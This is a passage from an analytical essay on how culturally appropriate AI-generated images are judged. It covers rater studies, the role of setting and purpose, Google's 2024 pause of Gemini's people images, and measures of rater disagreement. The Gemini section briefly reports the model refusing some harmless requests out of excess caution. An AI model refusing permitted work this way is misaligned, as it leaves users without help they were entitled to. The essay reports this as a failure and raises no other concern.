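The 390 raters came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The number per country ranged from 25 for Japan to 83 for South Africa. Raters had to be nationals of the country, born there, living there, and raised there for most of their first 18 years. The researchers dropped the residence rule for China because they would otherwise have found too few people. None of the criteria concerns religion, region or class, and Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that using nationality to stand for culture can hide minorities and diasporas.

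Raters scored each picture 1 if it matched the prompt, 0.5 if it matched partly and 0 if it did not. They were told to consider both *explicit expectations*, which the prompt states, and *implicit expectations*, which are what someone who knows the culture would expect to see even though the prompt doesn't mention it. For example, the prompt "People offering flowers to Saraswati statue" explicitly calls for people, flowers, a statue of this Hindu goddess and the act of offering. Implicitly it also calls for a temple or home altar, suitable clothes, and a statue with the goddess's usual attributes, such as a veena (a stringed instrument), white clothing or a swan. Raters who gave less than 1 had to say which kind of expectation the picture had failed to meet and explain why.

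### Stated and unstated expectations

About 4,800 ratings, or 44%, were below 1. Nayak and colleagues report how these ratings break down, so readers can calculate each group's share of all ratings.

| Expectations not met | Share of shortfalls | Number of ratings, roughly | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit only | 50.3% | 2,400 | 22% |
| Implicit only | 31.2% | 1,500 | 14% |
| Both | 17.9% | 860 | 8% |

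A test that checked only what the prompt states would therefore miss about 31% of the shortfalls, or 14% of all ratings, while one that checked only implicit expectations would miss half of the shortfalls. These results are a good argument for factual tests, since the models often failed to draw what the prompt explicitly requested.

Some of those failures had little to do with culture. For example, one rater saw no hug in a picture generated from a prompt for a casual hug between German friends at a café. The paper describes the 44% as missed cultural expectations, but that figure also includes failures like this one and every rating of 0.5.

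The raters' comments suggest that checking an explicit expectation sometimes takes an insider, and that outsiders can check some implicit ones with an insider's help. One prompt asked for Chinese villagers at a porridge feast for the Laba Festival. The picture showed porridge, but a rater objected that Laba porridge has at least eight ingredients. This was an explicit failure because the prompt had named the dish, yet most people outside China would have missed it. A Hindu wedding picture that lacks the sacred fire and the priest fails an implicit expectation, but anyone could notice they were missing once an insider had listed them.

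With a good enough list, a factual test could also catch many of the implicit failures, so the 31% doesn't measure how much such a test must miss. The test would have more trouble with a complaint like the parents' about the classroom picture.

The division also depends on how detailed the prompt is. These prompts were all under 15 words. If the wedding prompt had mentioned the fire, leaving it out of the image would have been an explicit failure. Nayak and colleagues had a language model add such details to the 200 prompts with the lowest scores. With the longer prompts, one image model's average score rose from 7.3 to 8.4 out of 10, although a program did the scoring.

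The balance between explicit and implicit failures also varied by model. OpenAI's GPT-Image matched the prompts best, averaging 0.85, and its failures were split about evenly between the two. The two weakest models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, averaged 0.66 and 0.63 and failed most often on what the prompt stated. Unstated expectations may therefore make up a growing share of failures as models get better at following instructions, but this is an inference from only four models, all of which now have successors.

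### What raters complained about in different countries

In Canada, Germany, Poland and Brazil, about two-thirds of the raters' comments were about something stated in the prompt. In India, China and South Africa, the comments were split about evenly between stated and unstated elements. In Japan and Iran, only about a third were about stated elements, and most were about unstated ones, such as a missing ritual, the wrong clothes or an implausible setting. Comments from Chile also leaned toward unstated elements, but less strongly.

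Nayak and colleagues conclude that models more often miss implicit expectations in Asia and the Middle East. But this conclusion rests on shares of comments, and a country could have a high share of implicit complaints just because it had few explicit ones. For Japan the conclusion looks sound, because its raters also gave low scores. On pictures that both men and women had rated, Japanese men averaged 0.60 and women 0.53, while German men averaged 0.80 and women 0.82. The case for Iran is weaker, because its averages of 0.68 and 0.74 were not far below Canada's 0.73 and 0.80.

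Raters may also have drawn the line between stated and unstated in different places. Asked about a picture of Canadians queuing outside a shopping mall for the Boxing Day sales, one rater wrote that nothing suggested the people were Canadian. That could count as an explicit failure, because the prompt contains the word "Canadians", or as an implicit one, because the prompt never says what would make them look Canadian. Words like "Iranian", "Brazilian" and "Japanese" were among those that raters most often marked as badly depicted, frequently because something specific to the country was missing. If Canadian raters tended to classify such failures one way and Japanese raters the other, the two countries' comments would differ even if the models had performed equally well for both.

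The form also asked whether each picture showed a stereotype. Raters said yes for 10% to 16% of each model's pictures, most often in Japan and Iran. These answers correlated only weakly with the overall score from 1 to 5 (a rank correlation of −0.21), while how well the picture matched the prompt had a correlation of 0.68 with that score.

Nayak and colleagues infer that stereotypes affected raters' overall judgement less than errors did. The form's wording suggests another explanation, because the overall score was for how well the image reflected the prompt. A Pakistani rater could reasonably give 5 to a picture of a bearded man at prayer because it matched the prompt, and still flag it as a stereotype. The result therefore can't show that people mind stereotypes less than errors. Testing that would require asking raters whether they would want others to see the picture, or whether they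 would use it themselves, as Mack and colleagues did.

Raters also saw only one picture from each model for each prompt. Nayak and colleagues concede that this makes stereotypes hard to identify. Participants in Qadri and colleagues' workshops, for example, complained that every man had a beard, a pattern that raters could not notice from one picture of one man.

### Who may speak for a culture

None of these studies' participants can speak for a whole country or community, whether they are twenty-five people for Japan or one academic for India's Dalits. Recruiting more people solves only part of the problem.

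Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a country's raters, and three raters drawn at random judge each picture. There is a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of the three belongs to the minority. In 97% of cases at most one does, and the other two can outvote her. With 30 raters per picture, about three would come from the minority, but their objection would still barely change the average. A larger sample gives a better estimate of average opinion in the country, but most people there may never have noticed how Dalits, for example, celebrate Diwali.

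Even the national average depends on who is in the pool of raters. In Chile, women gave pictures an average of 0.80 for matching the prompt and men 0.68, and 78% of the raters were men. On those figures, the Chilean average is 0.71, but equal numbers of men and women would have produced 0.74, a difference of about half the gap between the two best models. Scores also varied by age, averaging 0.68 among raters aged 45 and over and 0.75 among those under 25 across all ten countries.

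One remedy is to recruit from narrower groups, such as Dalits rather than Indians in general. Qadri and colleagues (2023) favour attention to such differences but doubt that the process can ever be complete. Every community includes people with more and less power, and a phrase like "the Dalit community" can hide this. Their own study required participants to speak English and did not recruit systematically by caste or class, so they acknowledge that its groups probably leaned towards wealthier people in cities. They advise researchers to keep asking whom a definition of the community leaves out.

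I think a better reply is to look at what such studies claim. Qadri and colleagues chose people for the range of things they might notice, and did not try to estimate how many South Asians would agree.

The Dalit academic's remark about Diwali is useful even if she isn't typical, because it raises a specific point that a researcher can look into by asking other Dalits or consulting photographs of their celebrations. But a claim such as "60% of Indians find this picture demeaning" needs a representative sample, which a focus group can't provide.

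Participants in workshops held by Kiden and colleagues concluded that members of a culture must carry out any evaluation of it. The researchers, who come from several continents, therefore began by judging pictures of their own cultures, then invited other members of those cultures to confirm or dispute their findings. Researchers who act as their own raters may find what they expect, and some of this team believed that the risks of image generators outweigh the benefits. The team discloses this in the paper, so readers can allow for it.

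The dispute involves two separate reasons for asking the people shown in a picture: they know more, and they have more at stake. Qadri and colleagues appeal to both. The first reason is a claim about knowledge, and it can be false in a given case. For example, an Indian rater in Nayak and colleagues' study faulted a picture of Sikh children on the grounds that Sikh girls don't wear turbans, but some do. Sikhs could correct that rater, and a photograph could also show the mistake.

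The second reason, that community members have a stake in how they are shown, holds even if they are wrong about turbans. A Dalit viewer can reject a picture of Dalits beside a sewer as a portrait of her community, even given evidence that some Dalits work there. But having a stake doesn't settle which members of a community should decide. A participant in the Pakistani workshop remarked that officials and ambassadors would want the country's pictures whitewashed, while "we want to have stray cats" and electricity poles. The ambassador and the participant are both Pakistani, and a researcher who recruits only one of them influences which pictures will score well.

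## Fixing the setting in which an image is judged

The ambassador and the workshop participant who wanted stray cats may disagree about Pakistan, or they may just have different uses for a picture in mind. An embassy choosing a photograph for a trade fair wants Lahore at its best, while someone illustrating an article about daily life wants the cats and the electricity poles. If an evaluator asks both of them whether a street scene is a good representation without saying what the picture is for, their scores may differ only because they guessed different uses.

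An evaluator can reduce the guessing by stating the setting. The classroom picture, with its cracked wall and barefoot children, can illustrate the parts of a setting.

| Part of the setting | What it covers | For the classroom picture |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What someone will use the picture for, and who will see it | A council brochure for new families, or a news report about repairs |
| Place and occasion | Where and when the scene happens | An ordinary lesson, or the week after a flood |
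| Familiar imagery | What viewers have already seen of the same people | Years of charity posters |
| Companion images | What else appears with the picture | Eleven varied classrooms, or eleven more cracked walls |

### What the picture is for

In March and April 2025, Kiden and colleagues held three two-hour online workshops with 34 people, 29 of whom described themselves as experts in a related field. The participants generated pictures together in Google's Gemini app, adding cultural details to a prompt step by step. They then added gait, hairstyles, tribal marks and other elements to a list of cultural elements that the researchers had compiled from their review of 27 studies. Finally, they discussed how to evaluate pictures for two uses, a history book and a fantasy novel.

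The two books need different standards. A medieval soldier carrying a gun from the wrong century misinforms the reader of a history book, but a fantasy novelist may have put the gun there on purpose. The novel still needs standards, because if every thief in its invented kingdom wears the recognizable dress of one real people, that people may feel insulted, even though the pictures aren't meant to show real history. Kiden and colleagues list the kinds of measures that participants proposed, such as counts, ratings and checks of historical fact, but they don't list which measures suited which book.

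The two uses help explain why the participants warned against a "universal test". They thought a judge needs to know both the culture and what the picture is for, and a universal test doesn't specify either.

Participants in Qadri and colleagues' Pakistani workshop faced the same problem with no particular use to consider. One asked whether they wanted AI pictures to "wash away our sins" by leaving out the electricity poles, and decided that this would not always be right. Another worried that insisting on realism would restrict the model's artistic ability. They would have had less to argue about if someone had told them the picture was for a documentary or a hotel lobby wall.

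### Where and when the scene happens

A Pakistani participant said that in a bazaar she would expect to see women in traditional clothes. She didn't expect the model to show a crop top there, "even though that is very me." An Indian participant would wear one of the pictured outfits in her village but not in the city. If the prompt is only "a Pakistani woman" or "an Indian woman", neither participant can say whether the clothes are right.

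The same applies to behaviour. One Indian participant objected to a picture of people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, because nobody does that there. Another said that people in Mumbai celebrate the Hindu festival of Ganesh Chaturthi on a massive scale, while some families elsewhere celebrate it quietly at home. So a picture of a small gathering could be right for a living room in Bangalore but wrong for a Mumbai street. The period matters too. One man thought a picture of Pakistan looked like the 1970s.

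Kiden and colleagues found similar mistakes when people from eight countries judged pictures of their own cultures. Prompts for a birthday party in Ireland produced leprechaun hats, shamrocks and Irish flags, which belong to St Patrick's Day. In pictures of everyday life, the Mexican group saw colourful Day of the Dead decorations, which people put up in October and November. Pakistani evaluators recognized the shalwar kameez, the national dress, but said it looked like a theatrical costume. Someone comparing the hats, decorations and clothes with reference photographs might have judged them all accurate.

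These complaints are still mostly factual. An evaluator can put the place and occasion in the prompt, for example "a woman buying vegetables in a Lahore bazaar on a weekday", and find out from photographs or local people what shoppers wear. The reference has to match the occasion as well as the country.

### What viewers have seen before

Photographs of the place are less help when a picture reminds viewers of other pictures. In one workshop held by Kiden and colleagues, participants asked for pictures of children engaging with technology, then of African children, and then of children in a Congolese village. A South African participant thought the last picture reflected everyday life in rural Africa. A British participant noticed that the African children looked regimented, while the children in the first picture seemed to be doing something less formal in a museum. She connected this with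 the images that aid organizations have circulated for years. The two women could agree on everything the village picture shows and still disagree about whether to use it.

Evaluators often named the images they had in mind. Mexicans blamed the Pixar film *Coco* for the decorations, and South Koreans said many pictures looked more like television dramas than like life in Korea. Irish evaluators living abroad reacted more strongly to the repeated pints of Guinness than those in Ireland, because the pints reminded them of slights they had experienced abroad. Each group had only about three people, so this is anecdotal, but it suggests that nationality alone doesn't determine what a picture brings to mind.

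Viewers may also react differently depending on who controls their country's public image. Kiden and colleagues think this helps explain why the Swiss group worried less about stereotypes than the Ugandan group. The Swiss group felt their country had more say in how others see it.

An evaluator can't control what viewers have seen before. But she can ask what the image reminds them of and record where they live, so that she doesn't mistake a low score prompted by memories of charity posters for a criticism of the image itself.

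### One picture or many

The man who objected that every Pakistani in the pictures had a beard also argued about clothes with the woman who had mentioned the crop top. She said the pictures should represent the culture rather than a small minority of women. He replied that all the pictures showed the same culture, and that "one of the four images" could show a woman from a modern society. They can both be right, because a picture of a woman in traditional dress may be a good choice on its own but a poor one when the other three images already show the same thing.

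An evaluator needs several pictures to detect such a pattern. Suppose 60% of the men in a city have beards. If a model matches that rate, any one picture of a man will show a beard 60% of the time, so a single beard is no evidence of a stereotype. All the men in a set of three will have beards about 22% of the time (0.6³), which is still fairly common. In a set of eight, this will happen less than 2% of the time (0.6⁸), so eight beards would be good evidence that the model exaggerates.

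Kiden and colleagues generated three pictures for each prompt and compared the range across related prompts, such as a person in a country and a person in one of its cities. This is better than judging one picture, but three is a small number for finding a pattern. The comparison is also reliable only if the model makes every picture afresh. The researchers noticed that pictures from similar prompts were often unusually alike when Gemini made them within a short time, even for different users. They suspected that the app was reusing earlier work. If so, the pictures in a set could resemble one another because the app was saving computing time, and an evaluator might mistake the resemblance for a stereotype in the model.

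Even a large set of images needs a baseline, and the right baseline depends on the place. The Kashmiri participant who wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs, and women of other religions, was comparing Kashmir with the rest of India as well as the West. She said that what counts as diversity elsewhere in India is the dominant culture where she lives. If a score rewarded a model for adding hijabs, pictures that she would find monotonous could therefore score well by the standards of Delhi or London.

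Participants in Kiden and colleagues' workshops wanted models to offer a range of pictures when a prompt leaves the setting open. A request for a "standard breakfast" nearly always produced bacon and eggs. Google had already tried to build variety into pictures of people, but the results forced it to withdraw the feature.

### Google's withdrawal of pictures of people

Gemini could generate pictures of people for about three weeks in February 2024. Google paused the feature after critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" over misleading pictures of historical figures (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The best-known pictures showed racially diverse Nazis. Users also found it hard to get pictures of white people at all, according to an essay in TIME.

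Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users who ask for football players, or for someone walking a dog, may want that variety. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as prompts about a particular historical context. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

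The AI-generated pictures of Nazis were factually wrong. Anyone with photographs of German units from the period could see, without a theory of interpretation, that a racially mixed unit was not typical. The pictures also mislead in a way that a list of errors would not convey, because they hide the racism on which the Nazi state was built.

The cause, however, was a failure to allow for the setting. The adjustment that gives a coach in Nairobi a useful picture of footballers also gives a history teacher a false picture of the German army. It would have raised Google's score on a benchmark that measured variety using undated prompts about footballers and dog walkers. Adding historical prompts, scored for accuracy, would probably have exposed the fault. Both are thin tests, so the case supports choosing prompts that cover different settings more than it supports replacing factual tests with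 discussion. The essay in TIME similarly criticised Google for not planning for foreseeable uses such as historical depictions.

So it was a failure of both fact and setting, and the refusals were a further problem. A benchmark that scores only finished pictures would miss them, because a refusal produces no picture.

A picture's purpose slightly affects how it should be judged. The same picture of soldiers could suit a poster for a play whose director casts actors regardless of race. Raghavan described Gemini as a tool for creativity and productivity, and recommended Google Search to people who need reliable information. He was in effect naming an intended use, but a teacher who asks a chatbot for a picture of German soldiers in 1943 has little reason to expect an invention.

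Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff "robust evals and red-teaming", according to MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024). Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Google began restoring Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in August 2024, first for paying users working in English, according to its *New in Gemini*. 9to5Google reported that the company said it had improved its evaluation sets in the meantime.

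### Writing the setting into the evaluation

After the workshops, Kiden and colleagues gave up their plan for a benchmark and developed a procedure that small groups can adapt to their own culture:

1. Each evaluator writes a positionality statement, a short account of who they are, which culture they belong to and how old they are.
2. The group chooses its themes and fixes the exact wording of the prompts, such as "Generate an image of a typical school in [country]".
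3. Before seeing any pictures, evaluators write down what these should and should not include.
4. Someone generates at least three pictures per prompt with each model.
5. Evaluators compare each picture with their written expectations and fill in a spreadsheet of ratings and comments. Other people from the same culture do the same.
6. Everyone discusses the results, including anything else about themselves that affected their judgement.

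Writing expectations down in advance is particularly useful because it turns some implicit expectations into a list that other people can read and dispute, and it stops evaluators from adjusting their standards to what the model produces.

Members of the research team tried the procedure on their own cultures (Irish, Mexican, Nigerian, Pakistani, Kazakh, South Korean, Swiss and Ugandan), with 16 outside evaluators, 13 of them women. The test used 312 pictures, three for each of 13 prompts in each of the eight countries. Evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly three-quarters of the pictures and found about half of those demeaning.

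The results depended heavily on the theme. Evaluators found 15% of the breakfast images demeaning, and rated the birthday party images worst for both stereotypes and demeaning content. A study that had asked only about breakfast would have made Gemini look much better. The results also varied between groups: the Swiss judged none of their pictures demeaning, the Nigerians 3% and the Ugandans 60%. Because the evaluators were few and not chosen at random, these figures can't be used to rank the countries.

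The procedure records who the viewers are well and compares several pictures, but none of its steps requires anyone to state what the pictures are for, although the workshop participants had stressed the importance of purpose. The spreadsheet has columns for the theme, prompt, country and model, but not for the intended use. An evaluator who writes down her expectations of "a typical school" still has to decide for herself whether the picture is meant for a textbook or a tourist brochure.

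One sentence before the third step would specify the setting. For the classroom picture, it might be: "The council will print this picture, without a caption, on the cover of a brochure for families moving to the town." Mack and colleagues similarly asked people to imagine choosing pictures for a presentation about disability.

Researchers could also measure how much the stated use affects ratings. They could randomly split parents into two groups and show both the same pictures, telling one group that the pictures are for the brochure and the other that they are for a news report about repairs. If the classroom picture averaged 1.8 in the first group and 3.9 in the second, and the groups were large enough to rule out chance, the stated use would explain the difference. A picture with a wrongly written sign might score badly in both groups.

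### What it would mean to measure context

*Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious change, with an argument based on hermeneutics, the study of how people interpret things and justify their interpretations. Kommers and colleagues call generative AI systems "context machines" because they work out the next word or pixel from what surrounds it. They argue that nobody can mark the results simply right or wrong, because meaning depends on context, several interpretations can be valid at once, and interpretations often conflict.

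They therefore want benchmarks to follow an exchange over several prompts, include the people who use the system, and measure cultural context as well as the model's output. They admit that the last recommendation is partly a call to test AI in the context where people will use it. Its more distinctive part is that evaluators should ask how and why an output is appropriate within a particular cultural framework. They cite as examples a benchmark that contrasts Chinese and American norms for viewers of AI-generated videos, and a dataset that organizes ratings by the raters' demographic group.

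Both examples are mainly about who is watching or rating. An evaluator applying the proposal to the classroom picture would still have to decide whether to record its purpose, the pictures beside it, or what the parents had seen before. Kommers and colleagues don't say how to choose among the endless possible contexts, who decides what is appropriate in each, or how to compare two models afterwards. They have described what Wallach and colleagues call a background concept, but have not yet defined it systematically or developed an instrument to measure it.

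The choice of contexts matters because the number of judgements grows quickly with each added use or audience. Judging 100 pictures for four uses, with three audiences and three raters from each audience, takes 3,600 judgements, compared with 300 for one use and one audience. Kommers and colleagues would not expect anyone to cover every context, since they deny that a comprehensive test of cultural production is possible. But an evaluator who can cover only two contexts could pick the two in which her model does best.

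### Suitability at scale

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AesCanvas*, turned suitability into a test that a program can score. Part of their dataset, called ContextCanvas, consists of 301 cases. Each gives an AI model a picture and a proposed use, and asks whether the picture suits it. The pictures include paintings, photographs, comics and film images, and the models being tested are judges of pictures, not generators. These examples give an idea of the cases:

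| Picture | Proposed use | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A moonlit tea scene with characters from a Japanese franchise | A poster for the Chinese Mid-Autumn Festival | No |
| A serene landscape of the Lotus-Eaters, who forget their journey home | A campaign for restful travel and a motivated return | No |
| Two fishers hauling a net in a tilting boat | A poster about teamwork | Yes |
| A withdrawn drinker in an elegant café | A public-health poster about addiction | Yes |

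The best model, Claude Opus 5, answered 91.7% of the cases correctly. Four models that specialize in judging pictures' beauty all scored below 30%, mostly because they approved attractive pictures for unsuitable uses. They would have scored higher by always answering no, which is correct in about 62% of the two-option cases.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether models change their answers when the decisive detail in a picture changes. They edited 36 unsuitable pictures to make them suitable, for example by replacing Japanese clothes and tea things with Chinese ones and adding mooncakes. GPT-5.2 correctly changed its answer from no to yes for 13 of the 36, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 10. Both models had scored above 70% on the full set of cases, so a good overall score doesn't guarantee that a model will change its answer when the decisive detail does.

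The benchmark shows that a program can easily score suitability if someone states the use and settles the answer beforehand. But settling the answer narrows the test, because real disputes about representation often have more than one reasonable answer. A panel of four researchers kept only 301 of 1,060 candidate cases, and one condition was that each case have a single correct answer. They dropped an old poster against drinking and driving because city officials today could understand its purpose and still reasonably reject its sensational design.

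Some of the remaining cases are also factual checks that specify a use for the image. In one, the picture is unsuitable for an exhibition about the British Army in the 1700s because the soldiers in it are American.

The benchmark also never tests the same picture in two uses, which would show most directly how the setting affects the judgment. Its 301 cases use 302 different pictures (one case has a pair), and its 36 edits change the picture but keep the use the same. Testing the effect of the setting would mean showing the same classroom picture on the brochure and in the news report. The panel could have admitted those two cases only if it could settle on one right answer for each, and the parents might not agree on the answer to either.

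## Handling judgements that disagree

Hu and colleagues could discard a case when their panel found more than one reasonable answer, but an evaluator who shows thirty parents the classroom picture can't discard the answers of parents who disagree. If twenty would be happy to see it on the brochure and ten are angry, she has to find out why they disagree before deciding how to use the numbers.

### Why raters disagree

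A parent may have misread the picture or may not know something the others know. Parents can also have different tastes or want different things from a picture of their town.

| Source of disagreement | In the classroom picture | Usual sign in the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One parent thinks a word on the blackboard is misspelt, but it isn't | No pattern across raters, and the same person may answer differently next week |
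| Gap in knowledge | One grew up elsewhere and thinks the tree outside the window is foreign | Answers depend on background, and change when someone supplies the fact |
| Taste | One finds the light gloomy and another finds it warm | Each person is consistent, but people with similar backgrounds still differ |
| What the picture ought to show | One wants the repairs made public and another wants the town to look its best | Raters describe the picture in the same way, and still disagree after talking about it |

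In *TangPoetryBench* (2026), a test of pictures generated from classical Chinese poems, some judgements were clearly wrong. Raters were asked whether any of the poem's text had leaked into the picture. They flagged 33 pictures, but when the researchers checked every image, they confirmed only 21 of those and found 20 more that the raters had missed. The researchers therefore gave each picture a single correct label instead of averaging the answers. A majority vote would not have been safe either, because it works only if most raters notice the fault.

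Gaps in knowledge are harder to see, because a guess looks like an opinion. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, let people answer "unsure" when they lacked the context to judge a picture, for example because they didn't understand a cultural reference. Differences in taste can remain even when everyone follows the same written criteria. Johnson and colleagues' annotators disagreed about whether the pattern on a guide cane was "too decorative".

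### Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers often summarize disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much raters disagree with how much they would disagree if their answers had nothing to do with the pictures:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each label ten items 0 or 1. Suppose the items are pictures, and 1 means "I see a stereotype". The table shows how many pictures received each pair of labels.

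| | Owen sees no stereotype | Owen sees a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Meg sees no stereotype | 5 pictures | 3 pictures |
| Meg sees a stereotype | 1 picture | 1 picture |

They differ on four pictures out of ten, so the observed disagreement is 0.4. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two answers drawn at random from all 20 (fourteen 0s and six 1s) differ, which is 2 × (14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.442, which is 0.095. It is this low despite six matches out of ten because two people who usually answer 0 will often match by chance.

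On a rating scale with equal steps, alpha weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2.

Alpha can also be low when raters rarely disagree. If Meg had answered 0 every time and Owen had answered 1 once, they would have matched on 90% of the pictures, but alpha would be exactly 0. A single objection gives no evidence that the two raters can distinguish between the pictures.

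Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, give 0.80 as the customary alpha threshold for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. These thresholds rest on the assumption, stated by Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, that observers are interchangeable, so another group with the same instructions should produce much the same data. Hayes and Krippendorff also count systematic disagreement as evidence of unreliability. That makes sense for counting the bands on the weaver's cloth. But if meaning depends partly on the viewer, raters are not interchangeable, and a low alpha could mean either that the evaluator has measured badly or that people see the picture differently.

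### Two readings of the same numbers

In the ten-country study by Nayak and colleagues, three raters scored each picture. Alpha was 0.32 for how well the picture matched the prompt, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score, all far below 0.667.

Some of the raters' comments suggest poor measurement. Two raters objected that the pierogi in a picture of a Polish family were not really pierogi, but one scored the picture 0 and the other 0.5. The instructions reserved 0 for pictures that got something essential wrong, and the two evidently disagreed about whether the dumplings were essential. Such differences may be natural in subjective judgements, as Nayak and colleagues believe, but a clearer rule about things named in the prompt would probably have prevented this one.

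The low agreement on image quality also suggests that cultural plurality is not the main cause of disagreement. If it were, we would expect more agreement about blur and distorted hands than about religious customs. This evidence is weak, because raters also gave pictures lower quality scores when a scene seemed implausible for the culture.

Nayak and colleagues deliberately recruited many different people and accept that this variety lowers agreement. They found a gap of 0.07 between the oldest and youngest raters, compared with about 0.01 between random splits of the ratings, so age seems to matter. But a group that is stricter about everything may still agree with the others about which pictures are best. Some of the gaps may also come from a few individuals. Chileans aged 45 and over averaged 0.45, compared with 0.77 for those under 25, but Chile had only 35 raters, with an average age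 of 31.

Alpha also doesn't reflect raters' reasons for their scores. One Brazilian rater thought the fish in a picture of a Good Friday meal looked raw, and another thought the family looked Asian. If both had given the picture 0.5, they would have counted as agreeing in the calculation of alpha.

Both readings are probably right to some extent, and the three figures can't show how much of the disagreement each explains. Even if most of it is random error, the comparison between models may still be reliable, because such errors largely cancel out over hundreds of pictures. The score of any single picture is much less reliable.

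### Data that would tell them apart

The simplest check is to ask the same people again a few weeks later, since a rater who contradicts herself is not expressing a settled view. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* reports this check for one community lead, whose judgements were reasonably coherent but partly random. Some disagreement between people may therefore come from each rater's own inconsistency.

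An evaluator also needs enough raters from each group to see whether its members agree with one another more than with outsiders. Lee and colleagues tested this with 626 generated pictures of food, fashion and architecture, half American in style and half Chinese. Five American and five Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, answered an evaluative question about each picture. Such judgements can differ by culture. Food from a convenience store, for example, suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh, reliable meals to many people in China.

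Agreement within each group, measured by alpha, was 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese. But the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12, and the averages typically differed by 1.77 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The two groups did agree closely about which culture each picture showed. Real plurality should produce this pattern of agreement within groups and disagreement between them, and pooling the ten raters would have hidden it. If one group gives a meal 2 and the other gives it 4, the average of 3 matches neither group's rating. The researchers chose many of the pictures because they expected the groups to disagree, so the study doesn't show how common such splits are.

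Rastogi and colleagues found a much less consistent pattern. Their dataset, DIVE, has about 32,000 ratings of how harmful people found 1,000 generated pictures and their prompts. The 637 raters came from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and people from at least 20 of those groups rated each picture. Overall reliability was only 0.24, partly because the researchers favoured pictures that trained safety raters had already disagreed about.

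Dividing the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else gives a ratio that is above 1 when members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Most ratios were close to 1. The highest, for Black raters aged 18 to 27, was about 1.4. If that group's agreement with outsiders was near the overall figure of 0.24, its members' agreement with one another was only about 0.34. Demographic groups therefore explain some of the disagreement, but people within the same group also disagreed a great deal.

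The wording of the question also affected how much raters disagreed. When raters were asked how harmful they themselves found the picture, a Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. When they were asked to estimate how harmful others would find it, the figure fell to 53%. An evaluator who asks people to answer for others may record less disagreement than exists.

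### Arguments over flattering pictures

Evaluators can also let raters discuss their judgements and see which disagreements remain. In the workshops held by Qadri and colleagues, the participant who knew of no Nauroz celebrations in Lahore or Karachi could learn about the holiday from the others. Qadri and colleagues call this a gap in knowledge and distinguish it from *ontological* disagreement, a fundamental difference over what an image represents and what it should represent.

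The Pakistani group's arguments about electricity poles and traditional clothes were of this kind. Some participants feared that showing women only in traditional clothes would make Pakistan look backward, while others wanted to keep such pictures because some women do dress that way. Everyone already knew that electricity poles exist and that some Pakistani women wear Western clothes, but they disagreed about whether a picture should correct a stereotype or show what a visitor would see.

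Qadri and colleagues report that discussion helped resolve some ontological disagreements, although not every conversation ended in consensus. They don't give ratings from before and after, so we can't tell how many people changed their minds and how many just stopped arguing. One Sri Lankan participant saw a benefit that doesn't depend on consensus, saying that five people would each notice something different in the same image and all would have "a more keen eye" next time.

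### Combining the answers

Evaluators eventually have to combine the judgements into a result. Suppose seven people, five from a country's majority and two from a minority, judge six wedding pictures from one model. Pictures 1 to 3 show minority weddings, and both minority raters find all three demeaning.

| Picture | Objections from majority raters (of 5) | Objections from minority raters (of 2) | Result by majority vote |
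|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Pass |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Pass |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | Pass |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | Pass |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | Pass |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | Pass |

By majority vote the model scores 100%, which hides the minority's objection. An average is a little better because it counts every judgement, and raters accepted the pictures in 30 of 42, or 71%. But pictures 1 and 4 get the same average, although one drew two scattered complaints and the whole minority rejected the other.

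Reporting the judgements by group shows the difference. Majority raters accepted the pictures 80% of the time and minority raters 50% of the time, and minority raters accepted none of the pictures of their own group's weddings.

Alpha for all seven raters is −0.10, which means they agree slightly less than they would by chance. It is about zero for the five majority raters alone and 1 for the two minority raters, who agree perfectly. An evaluator who discarded the data because of the low overall alpha would lose the only consistent judgement in the set. Two people are too few to show what a minority thinks, but their agreement is a good reason to recruit more minority raters.

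Real raters produce similar patterns. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings of a picture from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 pictures in the bias category, the Black, Latinx and South Asian groups each flagged between 24 and 28 that the remaining raters were likely to pass.

Majority voting still works well for factual questions when raters make independent mistakes. If each of three people has an 80% chance of recognizing a dish, the majority will be correct about 90% of the time.

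In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that the builder of a scoring system should decide openly whose judgements count. They train a model to predict how each rater would judge a new item. The builder then specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men, and the program draws many juries of that kind, predicts their verdicts and reports the median. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict. In the wedding example, an evaluator could give minority raters eight of the twelve seats for any picture of a minority wedding, and the first three pictures would fail.

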